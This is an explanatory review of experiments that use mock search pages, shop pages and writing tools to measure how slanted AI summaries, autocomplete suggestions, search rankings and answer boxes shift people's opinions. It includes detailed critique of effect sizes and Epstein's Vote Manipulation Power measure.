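# Mock-interface experiments on unchosen exposure to AI

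## Unchosen AI exposure and how experiments imitate it

Unchosen exposure to AI is contact with AI output that a person did not request and comes across while doing something else. For example, someone who asks Google about raw milk may find a machine-written answer, which Google calls an AI Overview, above the links. Someone shopping for a dog leash on Amazon may find a paragraph beginning "Customers say" that condenses the reviews. Both are AI summaries, short machine-written digests that appear on a page beside the material they condense. Unchosen exposure also includes sentence completions, such as the ending Gmail suggests for a sentence after someone types a few words of an email.

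In each case the company that runs the page decides whether AI text appears, where it goes and what it contains. The user's choice comes afterwards, if at all. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, AI Overviews are a core feature that users cannot turn off, although they can pick a "Web" filter after running a search. Gmail offers its completions by default, but users can switch them off in the settings, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*. Amazon began testing its review digests in the summer of 2023, according to *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on those digests. The exposure is unchosen only in the sense that the text appears before people have decided whether they want it. They can still look past a summary or type over a suggestion, and many do. This differs from opening ChatGPT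 with a question or being paid by researchers to debate with a chatbot.

These encounters are now common. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports an August 2025 survey that asked 5,153 US adults how often they came across such summaries. At least sometimes, said 65%, including 45% who said often or extremely often. Another 17% said rarely or never, and 13% were not sure. People may only half notice the summaries, so browsing records are a useful check on what they recall. Pew's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* examined the browsing of 900 adults during March 2025. It found that 58% ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, while 13% visited the website of a chatbot or other generative AI tool. The records leave out phone apps, and chatbot use has grown since, so the gap between unchosen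 and chosen exposure is probably narrower today.

Pew's figures do not cover writing tools. AI suggestions most often enter people's writing through email programs and word processors that show them at the cursor, according to *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how such suggestions change composition.

To test whether this text moves opinions, researchers need to control its slant, the side of an issue that the AI output favours. Wang and colleagues, for instance, took a real Amazon digest about a camera and reversed its phrases while keeping the structure. The autofocus was "fast and better than the A7Riii" in one version and slow and no better in the other. A writing tool's suggestions can also favour one side. In an experiment described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the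 assistant suggested text saying that it should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

### Why researchers build copies

The obvious experiment is to show a favourable summary to half of the people who search Google for raw milk and an unfavourable one to the other half, then find out what each half thinks, but only Google can run it. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) complain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms experiment on their users all the time but rarely disclose the results, and that they admit few outside academics, case by case. The best-known study made possible by inside access is Meta's "emotional contagion" experiment, which altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 Facebook users.

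Researchers outside a platform can partly control what its users see by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders their feeds, a method described in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024). The researchers control which posts appear but not their wording, and every participant sees different posts, a drawback that Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Outer Limits*. Their own extension swaps researcher-written posts and comments into real Reddit pages within the participant's browser, so nothing reaches Reddit itself. These tools are recent, and participants have to agree to install them.

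The more common solution is a mock interface: an imitation of a search page, feed, shop page or writing tool that the researchers build and whose content they control. Every participant can see the same results in the same layout, with one paragraph changed. The researchers give up some ecological validity, which is how closely the setting and behaviour in an experiment match those in ordinary life. Condom-Tibau and colleagues use the term to cover whether the page resembles the real thing, whether the outcome is actual behaviour or only a report of what someone would do, and whether the participants resemble the platform's users. The camera experiment shows that a study can meet one of these criteria without meeting another. The product descriptions were screenshots of real Amazon pages, but participants shopped for an imaginary friend, with no money at stake, and said how likely they were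 to buy.

### From recruitment to debriefing

Most of these experiments follow much the same order. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a search-page experiment that illustrates this order but departs from it at one instructive point.

Xu and colleagues recruited 2,004 US adults in April 2025 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The sample matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each person earned a dollar, and half finished in under five minutes.

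**Baseline questions.** Many experimenters first ask participants what they already think, so that they can subtract each person's starting point from the final answer. Xu and colleagues asked for no prior opinion, and they asked about familiarity with the topic only after participants had seen the page, to avoid drawing attention to it. Wang and colleagues asked each participant the same two questions after the product description, again after either the digest or the reviews, and once more after the other. Repeated questions measure changes in opinion more precisely, but they also make the subject of the study rather obvious.

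Software then randomly assigns participants to conditions. In the search experiment, it gave each participant one of four topics (raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food) and one of five versions of the page. Four versions had a summary that stressed either benefits or harms and appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page. The fifth, the control, had no summary.

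**The page or tool.** Every version of the page showed the same twelve results in random order: four favourable, four unfavourable and four neutral. Xu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write summaries of about 100 words from those results, instructing it to stress only one side. Since the summaries drew only on the results below them, the control group had the same facts available, and any difference between groups must come from how the facts were selected and presented. The links did not work and their web addresses were fictitious, so that the reputation of real sources would not affect the comparison. Xu and colleagues concede that this may have made the page less realistic. In a writing experiment, the page is a text box where the participant writes a short essay.

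After seeing the page, participants rated drinking raw milk, for example, on three six-point scales: bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. The average of the three ratings was the attitude score. Participants also said how likely they were to drink raw milk and whether they supported restricting its sale.

An **awareness check** is a question about whether participants noticed the AI output, its slant or the purpose of the study. It belongs after the outcome questions, because asking earlier would draw attention to what is being tested. Xu and colleagues asked whether the results had contained an AI summary, and 387 of the 2,004 participants gave an answer that did not match the page they had seen. Participants can also notice the text without noticing its slant. In the autocomplete experiments that Science News reported, about three quarters of the people who received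 AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", although the researchers had deliberately biased the assistant.

**Debriefing.** Finally, the researchers tell participants what they manipulated and correct anything false. In the search experiment, they debriefed participants whose page had contained false information.

### What randomisation buys, and how to read an effect

In ordinary life, people who often see AI summaries differ from those who seldom do. In Pew's 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 saw them at least often, against 23% of those aged 65 and over, and graduates saw them more than non-graduates. Comparing the two groups' opinions would therefore largely mean comparing people of different ages and education levels. Experiments instead randomly assign people to versions of a page, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance, even in traits nobody measured. These chance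 differences shrink as the groups grow. Xu and colleagues planned for about 400 people per version, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations.

Nearly every result in this field is reported in standard deviations (SDs). An SD effect is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers, which lets readers compare studies that used different scales. Cohen's *d* is one version. In the search experiment, the average attitude was 3.81 among people who saw a summary stressing benefits and 3.43 in the control group. Individual answers had a standard deviation of nearly 1.6 points, so the gap of 0.38 is roughly a quarter of an SD. If an experiment compares a favourable summary with an unfavourable one, without a group that saw neither, it measures the two effects combined, and the result can look twice as large as the effect of one summary.

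The quarter of an SD is an effect of assignment: the average difference between everyone whom the lots put in the treatment group and everyone in the control group, whether or not they saw the material. Some of those people never read the summary. Of the 1,608 participants whose page had one, 1,214 said that they had noticed and read it. The effect on the exposed is the estimated effect on the people who received the material because of their assignment. If assignment does nothing to those who missed the material, and nobody in the control group could see it, the sum is short:

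effect on the exposed = effect of assignment ÷ share of the treatment group who received the material

For the search experiment that would be 0.25 ÷ 0.755, or about 0.33 SD. This is probably too high, because Xu and colleagues point out that the AI label was in small type and some participants may have read the summary without recognising it as AI. People who did not report seeing a summary still spent an average of 91 seconds on the page, against 101 seconds for those who did. If many of them took in the text, the divisor should be closer to 1. Comparing readers with skippers instead would bring back the problem that randomisation removed, because participants were not randomly assigned to read or skip the summary, and those who read it may be more patient or more trusting of AI.

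Forced exposure and demand effects also affect how the results can be interpreted. In a forced-exposure design, researchers assign participants to see the material and give them no way to avoid it. The task in the search experiment consisted of the page with the summary, so participants could not go to another website or refine the query. A demand effect is a change in answers caused by participants guessing what the researcher expects. Someone who answers three questions about raw milk just after reading a glowing paragraph about it may guess that the researchers are looking for persuasion and answer more favourably to oblige them. Random assignment does not prevent this, because people who saw a favourable summary would make different guesses from people who saw a hostile one.

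### Shown, read and accepted

AI text influences someone in ordinary life only if it appears on their screen, they read it, and they accept what it says, at least a little. The share of people influenced is the product of the shares who get through each step. Suppose 1,000 people search for raw milk in a month, 60% of them get a page with a slanted summary, half of those read it, and one reader in ten comes away with a changed opinion. Then the summary has changed the minds of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03 of the searchers, or 30 people.

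In a mock search page experiment with 1,000 people, again with invented numbers, everyone gets the summary. Perhaps 80% read it, because the researchers are paying them to browse the page. If one in ten readers is persuaded, as before, 80 people change their minds. The measured effect is nearly three times as large, even though the summary is equally persuasive in both cases.

A mock interface therefore sets the first link at 100% by design. Pay and instructions make the second link, reading, more likely but don't guarantee it, and researchers measure it only roughly, by asking participants or timing them. The experiment is meant to measure the last link, acceptance, though strictly the effect of assignment captures reading and acceptance together. Writing tools make acceptance a little harder to measure. Software can log whether a participant used a suggestion in the essay, but that doesn't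 show whether the participant adopted its view, and Science News reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggestions.

Evidence on the first two links in real life has to come from other sources, and it is patchy. Browsing records such as Pew's show how many people met at least one summary in a month, but not how many met one on a disputed subject. Evidence on reading comes mainly from surveys. *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) for Pew, reports that 60% of US adults said in February 2026 that they read AI search summaries, 30% said that they did not and 10% were unsure. A year earlier, YouGov found that 38% read the summary and 36% skipped it for the ordinary results. These are shares of people describing their habits, so the multiplication cannot simply use them as the chance that a given summary gets read. The acceptance rate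 may also differ from the one on the mock page, because forced exposure puts the text before people who would normally have skipped it, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than people who choose to read such summaries.

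## Simulated search engines with slanted results and answer boxes

Years before search engines wrote summaries, psychologists built mock search engines to test whether the order of the links could change people's minds. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that it could. People who searched a list with one candidate's most flattering pages at the top tended to prefer that candidate afterward. Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). Their study comprised five experiments with 4,556 people in the US and India, according to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series. Although no AI wrote any of the text in these experiments, a ranking is unchosen in much the same way as an AI summary, because the user asks for information and someone else decides what comes first.

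### How Kadoodle works

Kadoodle, the Google imitation that Epstein's group uses, offers five pages of results with six results on each. The results and the web pages behind them are copied from the internet, but the pages are images, so participants can't follow their links to other sites. Participants can search for up to 15 minutes or click "End Search" at any time.

The slant comes entirely from the ranking. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, describe a replication that used this method with 1,137 US residents, recruited in March 2016 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Separate experiments asked whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Anyone who claimed strong beliefs about the topic could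 not take part.

For the AI topic, five independent raters scored 30 web pages on how strongly they favored or opposed AI. A third of the participants saw the pages ranked from most pro-AI to most anti-AI, a third saw the reverse order, and a control group saw pro and anti pages alternately. All three groups could reach the same 30 pages. Participants read a short paragraph for each side, answered questions about their opinions, searched, and then answered the same questions again.

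The order of search results could matter simply because people read the top ones and stop. Epstein and Li think trust matters too. They cite an estimate that 86% of searches are for simple facts, and the right answer to those is almost always at the top. People may learn from this that higher results are more likely to be true, and apply the same rule to questions with no single right answer.

### Vote Manipulation Power

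Epstein's group reports its results in a measure of its own, Vote Manipulation Power (VMP), or just Manipulation Power when there are no candidates. It is the percentage growth in the number of people who choose the favoured side, with both slanted groups counted together:

VMP = (supporters after the search − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

A supporter here is anyone who picks the side that their own search results favour. In the sexual orientation experiment, the slanted groups had 135 supporters before searching and 159 afterwards, an increase of 17.8% (24 ÷ 135).

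Of the 252 people in the two groups, the number who held the favoured view rose from 135 (53.6%) to 159 (63.1%), an increase of 9.5 percentage points. VMP is nearly twice as large, at about 18%, because it divides the gain of 24 by the 135 who already agreed, so it does not mean that 18 in every 100 people changed sides. If only 50 people had agreed at the start, the same gain would have produced a VMP of 48%.

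The same conversion works for all three topics:

| Topic | Favoured side before | After | People in slanted groups | Manipulation Power | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 124 | 155 | 246 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 136 | 178 | 286 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 135 | 159 | 252 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

These shifts are still substantial for one short search. The average participant moved about one point towards the favoured side on an 11-point preference scale, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

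Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that VMP adds the effects of two opposite campaigns, although a real search engine could run only one at a time. Her example is the first experiment in the 2015 study, with 34 people in each group. When the results favoured candidate A, A's supporters rose from 8 to 22. When they favoured candidate B, B's supporters rose from 23 to 24. VMP combines these into 15 new supporters on a base of 31, or 48%. But the campaign for A won over 41% of its group and the campaign for B 3%, an average of 22%, and the 48% figure doesn't show how much the effect depended on the candidate. Zweig also shows that VMP can exceed 100% with three candidates.

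In an evenly split two-way race, VMP is about double the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, so Zweig is right that Epstein and Robertson were wrong to describe it as that proportion. Their formula for the winning margin still holds, because VMP equals the margin that the slant would create. Zweig also complains that they ignored the control group, which itself drifted towards candidate A. This seems less serious, because a general drift towards A adds supporters of the favoured candidate in one slanted group and removes them in the other, so most of it cancels out.

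### The Answer Bot Effect

In 2014 Google began placing a box with a single answer, usually with a link, above some search results. These boxes, also called featured snippets, are the closest predecessors of AI summaries. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, by Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), reports three experiments with 1,736 US participants that tested these boxes and a simulated voice assistant.

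The researchers needed undecided voters, so they asked Americans to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010. They excluded anyone who claimed to know a lot about Australian politics. The remaining participants rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 2 out of 10, read two neutral biographies of around 150 words, and said whom they would vote for. They then searched Kadoodle, the mock search engine, and voted again.

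Experiment 1 had 421 participants in four groups. The search results favoured either Gillard or Abbott, and appeared with or without an answer box that favoured the same candidate. The pro-Gillard box began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", while the pro-Abbott box contained the same claim about Abbott and a quotation describing Gillard as "clueless about what needs to be done" to improve education.

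VMP was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The box reduced the average number of results people clicked by 21%, from 4.25 to 3.35. People spent 254 seconds searching without the box and 240 with it, a difference also within the range of chance.

The slanted results may have already moved everyone who could be moved, so Experiment 2, with 177 participants, alternated the results between the candidates and slanted only the answer box. This produced a VMP of 38.6%, the paper's headline figure for answer boxes. The shift in percentage points is about half that. In their discussion, Epstein and colleagues calculate that a VMP of 39% would move 19.5 of every 100 undecided voters, turning an even split into roughly 69 to 30. On the 11-point scale the shift was 0.26 SD, almost the same as Xu and colleagues' result for AI summaries, though a VMP of 38.6%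 sounds far more alarming.

The evidence that answer boxes reduce searching is weaker. In Experiment 2, people who saw a box clicked 14% fewer results but searched for 8% longer, and neither difference was statistically reliable. The evidence that boxes reduce clicking therefore comes from Experiment 1, and neither experiment establishes that they shorten searches, although the abstract mentions both effects.

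In Experiment 2, the box changed votes without reliably changing how much participants liked or trusted the candidates, or their overall impressions of them. Epstein and colleagues argue that the boxes contained almost no information about the candidates, so participants had little to form an impression from. That is plausible, but it leaves unclear why the votes changed. Participants may have taken the advice of what looked like a search engine, or they may have guessed what the experimenters wanted.

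Experiment 3 used "Dyslexa", an imitation of Amazon's Alexa, instead of the page, and the candidates were Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten from Australia's 2019 election. The 1,138 participants clicked one, four or six questions from a list of ten and heard the answers. The VMP was 43.8% after one answer and 65.8% after six slanted answers (0.42 and 1.04 SD on the preference scale). In some groups the second answer favoured the other candidate, to disguise the slant. With six answers, this reduced the VMP from 65.8% to 50.0% and the share of people who reported bias from 41% to 7%.

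These are the largest shifts in the paper, but they are the least relevant to unchosen exposure because the participants had asked for the answers. The answers also supplied what sounded like facts. In one version, Morrison wanted closer relations with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other version swapped the names, so at most one could be true. An American who knew nothing else about either man would have good reason to change preference after hearing that. Six answers also contain more claims than one, so the larger shift after six answers does not isolate the effect of repetition, which Epstein's group studied separately in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*.

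### From the simulator to real voters

Participants who know nothing about an election should be easy to influence, and Epstein and Li accept that their results apply mainly, perhaps only, to people without strong opinions. The best test of how much this matters is an experiment in the original 2015 study, which recruited Indian voters just before a real election between three candidates they already knew. The VMP fell to 10.6%. In Zweig's recount, the favoured candidate gained 29 supporters out of 709 people in one group, 16 out of 688 in another and 32 out of 753 in the last. That is 2% to 4% of voters, which could still decide a close election but is much smaller than the effects that made the study famous.

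Those claims were that biased rankings can shift undecided voters by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some demographic groups. Zweig traces both to the Indian experiment. Epstein and Robertson reached 19.8% by leaving out people who had abandoned the favoured candidate after searching, reasoning that a search engine could identify such people and not show them the slanted list. The 80% came from one of many subgroups they examined, and with enough small subgroups, one will show a huge effect by luck.

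In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung write that they were initially suspicious of the study and expected to find noise, but instead found 60 comparisons that all went in the predicted direction. They accept that the effect is real in the laboratory but doubt that it is as large outside, partly because the slant was so extreme: participants had to reach the fourth or fifth page of results to find anything strongly favourable to the other candidate. The boxes in the 2022 experiments were also extreme. Google has displayed one-sided snippets, and Epstein and colleagues reproduce one that recommends Google Play Music over Spotify, but a box that opens by naming the better candidate for prime minister is unusually blunt.

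Aaron Brown, a statistician who reviewed the research for Reason's *Does Google Secretly Manipulate Us To Vote for Democrats?*, found no obvious flaw in the experiments but objects to the vote totals that Epstein derives from them. The 2022 paper, for example, calculates that slanted answers could move more than 2.9 million votes, assuming that 10% of 150 million American voters are undecided. Brown argues that such calculations treat the search engine as the only influence on a voter, when family, religion and advertising also matter. He also suspects that the people whom five minutes of searching can sway are the least likely to vote. For comparison, he cites a 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users that did measure actual voting, in which the most effective message raised turnout by 0.4%.

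Epstein told Reason that stated intentions predict votes very well and that his estimates are conservative. He argues that people discount advertisements but think computer output is neutral, and that a real search engine can influence them repeatedly. Epstein and Li add that Kadoodle probably understates Google's power because it lacked answer boxes and search suggestions in their experiments. But adding an answer box to an already slanted list in 2022 made no detectable difference to votes, so the lack of boxes is weak support for this claim. Neither paper followed participants after the session, so it is unclear from them whether the first shift lasted long enough for a second to build on it.

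### Independent studies of debated topics

Epstein's group has replicated its own result more than once. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) measured a shift of 39.0% in a replication, part of a set of experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Researchers outside the group, using their own simulators and less lopsided lists, have found it much harder to detect an effect of ranking on attitudes.

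In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered experiment to learn why biased search rankings change attitudes. They recruited people with weak or neutral opinions, who should be the most susceptible. Attitude change did not differ between the rankings. They suggested that how much of each viewpoint people are exposed to may matter more than the order of the results.

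In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) used a larger sample of 1,321 people, each of whom already had an opinion on zoos, homework, school uniforms or social networks. Participants ran three searches in a row and had to open at least three results each time. They picked each query from a list, but their choice did not affect the results. Some result pages put articles they agreed with at the top, some put opposing articles there, and some were balanced. Attitudes softened by an average of 0.8 points on a scale from −3 to +3, nearly all of it after the first search, but the amount was similar whatever the slant. Researchers who had tested only a slanted page and compared attitudes before and after could have mistaken this change for persuasion.

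Only Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, let people write as many of their own queries as they liked, provided that each contained the assigned topic, but every query returned the same 40 results in a new order. Their 257 participants had strong views on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. The more biased rankings put the opposing view at the top, which led participants to give a larger share of their clicks to articles they disagreed with. However, 49 participants (19%) clicked nothing, and about two thirds of those had been given the more biased rankings. Cau and Tintarev asked for attitudes again after the search but analysed only clicks and search behaviour, so their results can't be compared with the opinion shifts Epstein found.

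*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) also found that clicking appeared to matter. Participants saw a debatable statement and up to ten search results, in either the most balanced or the most one-sided order available. With real web pages, about half of the participants opened at least one. The ranking did not reliably predict final opinions across all 225 trials, but it did in the 99 where someone had clicked. In those trials, the estimated difference between a balanced order and a fully one-sided one was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. This fits the idea that a ranking works by steering people to pages, but the evidence is tentative because the result is only just statistically significant and people who click are not a random subset. Clicking also cannot be the full explanation, because Wang and Liu required it and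 still found no difference.

None of these ranking studies found shifts as large as Epstein's. Differences in study design explain some of the gap. Wang and Liu, like Cau and Tintarev, studied people who already held opinions, and no other study ordered 30 pages from one extreme to the other. The null result from Draws and colleagues is harder to explain, since their participants, like Epstein's, had no strong views.

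Independent studies have supported the effect of answer boxes more than that of slanted rankings. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) found that users tended to adopt whichever side a snippet took on topics such as school uniforms, and that they used its way of weighing the question when arguing for their own view. A slanted ranking has little effect until a reader opens several links, whereas an answer box presents its argument on the results page.

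## Mock search pages with slanted AI summaries

AI summaries also present an argument on the results page, but they can be one-sided in a way that answer boxes usually are not. A featured snippet quotes a single web page and inherits its slant. A summary condenses several pages, so it can favour one side just by leaving facts out. Xu and colleagues built their search-page experiment around such summaries.

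### Eight summaries of the same results

Each participant saw what looked like a Google search for "what should I know about raw milk?", or the same question about one of the other three topics. Xu and colleagues wrote the results' titles and previews using material from the CDC and FDA, two US health agencies, and other sources they considered credible. For raw milk, one favourable result was about studies linking it to fewer childhood allergies, and one unfavourable result was about kidney failure and paralysis. The researchers checked the slant of all 48 headlines by having OpenAI's o1 model classify them. The model's labels matched the intended ones for 45, and the researchers edited the other three until they matched too.

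Each of GPT-4o's one-sided summaries had an introduction and four subheadings, such as "Digestive Health" and "Immune System Support" in the one favouring raw milk. The one against raw milk listed *E. coli*, *Salmonella* and bird flu, and neither summary mentioned opposing arguments.

Each topic had one summary per side, eight in all, so the results depend partly on those particular texts. The favourable summary of fluoridation broadly agrees with official health advice in the US, while the favourable summary of raw milk contradicts it. Xu and colleagues analysed the topics only together. With only about 100 people for each combination of topic and page version, separate analyses could not have shown much. They did not ask participants whether the summaries seemed one-sided, on the grounds that they had already checked the fixed texts themselves.

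### What moved and what did not

Benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.375 points on the six-point scale, or a quarter of an SD, and harm summaries lowered them by 0.398 points, or 0.27 SD. Both effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. The control group's average was close to the middle of the scale, so the summaries moved a nearly neutral group in one direction or the other. Excluding the 387 people who misreported whether their page had a summary did not change the pattern.

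An effect of a quarter of an SD is easy to overstate. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the benefit group would be more favourable than one from the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

According to the abstract, behavioural intentions and policy support also aligned more closely with the summary's stance. The separate comparisons support this only for harm summaries, which lowered people's stated likelihood of consuming the product by 0.347 points and shifted policy support by 0.340. Benefit summaries raised that likelihood by 0.146 points (p = 0.15) and shifted policy support by 0.063 (p = 0.49), but chance could easily explain both changes.

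The abstract's wording rests on a joint test of the benefit and harm contrasts, which gives a significant result if either one is far enough from zero. A strong effect of harm summaries can therefore make the result significant even if benefit summaries have no effect. Xu and colleagues adopted the joint test after registering their analysis plan, explaining that it fits their hypothesis better and has more statistical power. Those reasons are sound enough, but a reader of the abstract would not guess that half of the comparisons on intentions and policy found no significant effect.

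When Xu and colleagues directly compared the strength of harm and benefit summaries, the difference was not statistically significant for either intentions (p = 0.27) or policy (p = 0.10). We therefore can't conclude that warnings change intentions and praise does not.

The policy results are also odd. The questions were about support for restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk, but scores fell after harm summaries. Taken literally, the scores mean that a warning about raw milk made people less willing to restrict it. Xu and colleagues presumably reversed the scores, so that a higher number means less support for restrictions, but they do not say so.

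The presence of a slanted summary mattered more than its placement. Even in the middle of the page, summaries moved average attitudes by about 0.3 points in either direction. Harm summaries at the top lowered attitudes by a further 0.255 points (0.17 SD). Benefit summaries at the top raised them by a further 0.145 points, a difference within the range of chance. Placement had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support. Xu and colleagues attribute its effect on attitudes to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives.

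### Separating slant from presence

Because the control page had no summary, each comparison with it combines the effect of adding a summary with the effect of the summary's slant. Adding any summary could affect opinions, for example if an official-looking paragraph about raw milk makes the subject seem more respectable. Xu and colleagues did not show another group a balanced summary, which would have separated the two effects.

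Their figures still allow an estimate if one is willing to make an assumption. Suppose that the presence of a summary changes attitudes by the same amount, P, whichever side it takes. Suppose also that the slant, S, pulls equally hard in both directions. Then:

benefit contrast = P + S = 0.375

harm contrast = P − S = −0.398

Half the difference between the contrasts gives the slant effect: S = (0.375 + 0.398) ÷ 2, or about 0.39 points. Their average gives the presence effect: P = (0.375 − 0.398) ÷ 2, or about −0.01. On this assumption, practically the whole effect on attitudes comes from the slant. The same arithmetic works for the other outcomes:

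| Outcome | Benefit summary against none | Harm summary against none | Slant effect | Presence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | +0.375 | −0.398 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Intentions | +0.146 | −0.347 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Policy support | +0.063 | −0.340 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

The presence effect is less certain than the slant effect because it depends on the 396 people in the control group, while the slant effect compares two groups of about 800 people each. For attitudes, the margin of error around P is roughly 0.16 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a presence effect of a tenth of an SD.

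The bigger problem is the assumption that harm and benefit slants shift attitudes by the same amount, since people often give bad news more weight than good news. Suppose that a harm slant lowers attitudes by 0.50 points, a benefit slant raises them by 0.27, and the presence of any summary raises them by 0.10. The contrasts would then be +0.37 and −0.40, almost exactly what Xu and colleagues found, and the calculation would put the presence effect at about zero instead of 0.10.

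The negative numbers in the last column of the table are ambiguous in the same way. They could mean that any summary makes people a little warier, or that harm summaries are more persuasive than benefit summaries. Xu and colleagues' test of whether harm summaries were more persuasive cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it tests whether the benefit and harm contrasts add up to zero, which is the same as testing whether P is zero.

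Comparing averages can also miss a presence effect. A balanced summary might make enthusiasts more doubtful and sceptics more open, changing many minds without changing the mean. Wang and Liu found that opinions softened in this way among people who used their mock search engine, whatever the slant of the results. Xu and colleagues could not look for this because they did not ask for opinions beforehand. Presence may affect behaviour as well. ISB's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that on real Google pages, clicks on ordinary results fell by about 40% where AI Overviews appeared. The mock page had nothing to click, so it could not show such an effect.

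### Reading time and the missing links

A page with a summary has more text than a page without one, so Xu and colleagues checked whether the summary simply held people's attention for longer. They found no significant difference among the five groups in time spent on the page. But the control group averaged 86 seconds, while the four summary groups each averaged between 95 and 103, and 99 when pooled. The pooled gap of about 12 seconds is more than two and a half times its standard error, so people probably did stay longer when there was a summary.

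This does little to weaken the main finding. People who saw benefit summaries stayed for 101 seconds on average and those who saw harm summaries stayed for 97, yet their attitudes moved in opposite directions, which extra time cannot explain. Reading 100 words takes about 25 seconds at an ordinary speed, twice the extra time people spent. Those who read the whole summary therefore probably read less of the results beneath it, which may be one of the ways a summary influences people.

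The median time for the whole study, including questions, was 4 minutes 34 seconds, and half of the people who correctly reported seeing a summary had left the search page within 70 seconds. Few participants could have read twelve results closely in that time. A summary should influence people most when they skim, but people also skim real search pages, so it is hard to say how much the short visits inflate the measured effect.

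The invented sources could bias the effect in either direction. Participants could not tell from web addresses such as factcenter.com and datapoint.com whether a claim came from a health agency or a raw milk enthusiast. On a real page, a suspicious reader could notice that the warnings came from the FDA and the praise from a dairy, or open the links to check. But a real summary that cited the FDA might also be more convincing than one with no recognizable source.

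Participants also had no reason of their own to look up raw milk. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real searchers choose their own search terms, which often reflect what they already believe, and that these terms affect the results. They argue that the static page isolates the summary's effect and fairly imitates coming across AI text while browsing. They had also run a study with clickable results, which was still under review.

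### Who the summaries persuade

Benefit summaries had more effect on attitudes among people who considered themselves unfamiliar with the topic and among people who generally trusted AI to provide accurate information. Neither familiarity nor trust made a detectable difference to the effect of harm summaries on attitudes, but people who trusted AI more showed larger shifts in intentions and policy support.

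These subgroup findings may not show who is most at risk, because participants answered the questions about familiarity and trust after they had seen the page. Someone who found the summary convincing may have reported more trust in AI as a result, and someone who had just learned several surprising things about fluoride may have felt more or less familiar with the subject. Xu and colleagues also adjusted their main estimates for both answers, which can distort an estimate if the treatment changed those answers. The adjustment hardly matters here, because the unadjusted averages give a slant effect of 0.38 points and a presence effect of zero, but there is no similar check for the subgroup findings.

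Participants who had read a summary rated summaries about harms as more useful than summaries about benefits, but did not trust them more. Neither slant nor position affected how many people said they would turn the summaries off if they could.

Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered randomised experiment on a large, representative US sample. On average, participants trusted AI search results less than traditional ones. Reference links increased their trust in the AI results, even when the links were wrong or invented. The summaries on the mock health pages had no links, while Google's normally have them. If trust makes people easier to persuade, real summaries may be more persuasive than the mock ones were.

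*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The researchers chose this policy because few people know much about it. They randomly varied whether the AI search material favoured or opposed the system, and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic, meaning flattering and eager to agree. They varied slant and tone independently, so they could estimate each effect separately. Slant strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own.

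People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both, which fits the familiarity result for benefit summaries. People with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible to the slant, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found. Those who believed that machines are more objective and accurate than people, a rule of thumb psychologists call the machine heuristic, were more susceptible.

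One possible explanation is the order of the questions. The voting experiment looked at trust that people already had, while Xu and colleagues asked about trust after participants had seen the page. Another is that Xu and colleagues' single question about accuracy captured both general comfort with AI and faith in machine objectivity, which may have opposite effects. Neither experiment was designed to settle this, and it is too early to call trusting users the vulnerable ones.

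The voting experiment is also further from unchosen exposure than its title suggests. A Syracuse University task page whose design matches the experiment's, and which was apparently built for it, has participants ask a "Policy Assistant AI" how ranked-choice voting works or what its drawbacks are, over three to five exchanges. The instructions strongly hint at the study's purpose by stating that the AI may present different perspectives "depending on the condition".

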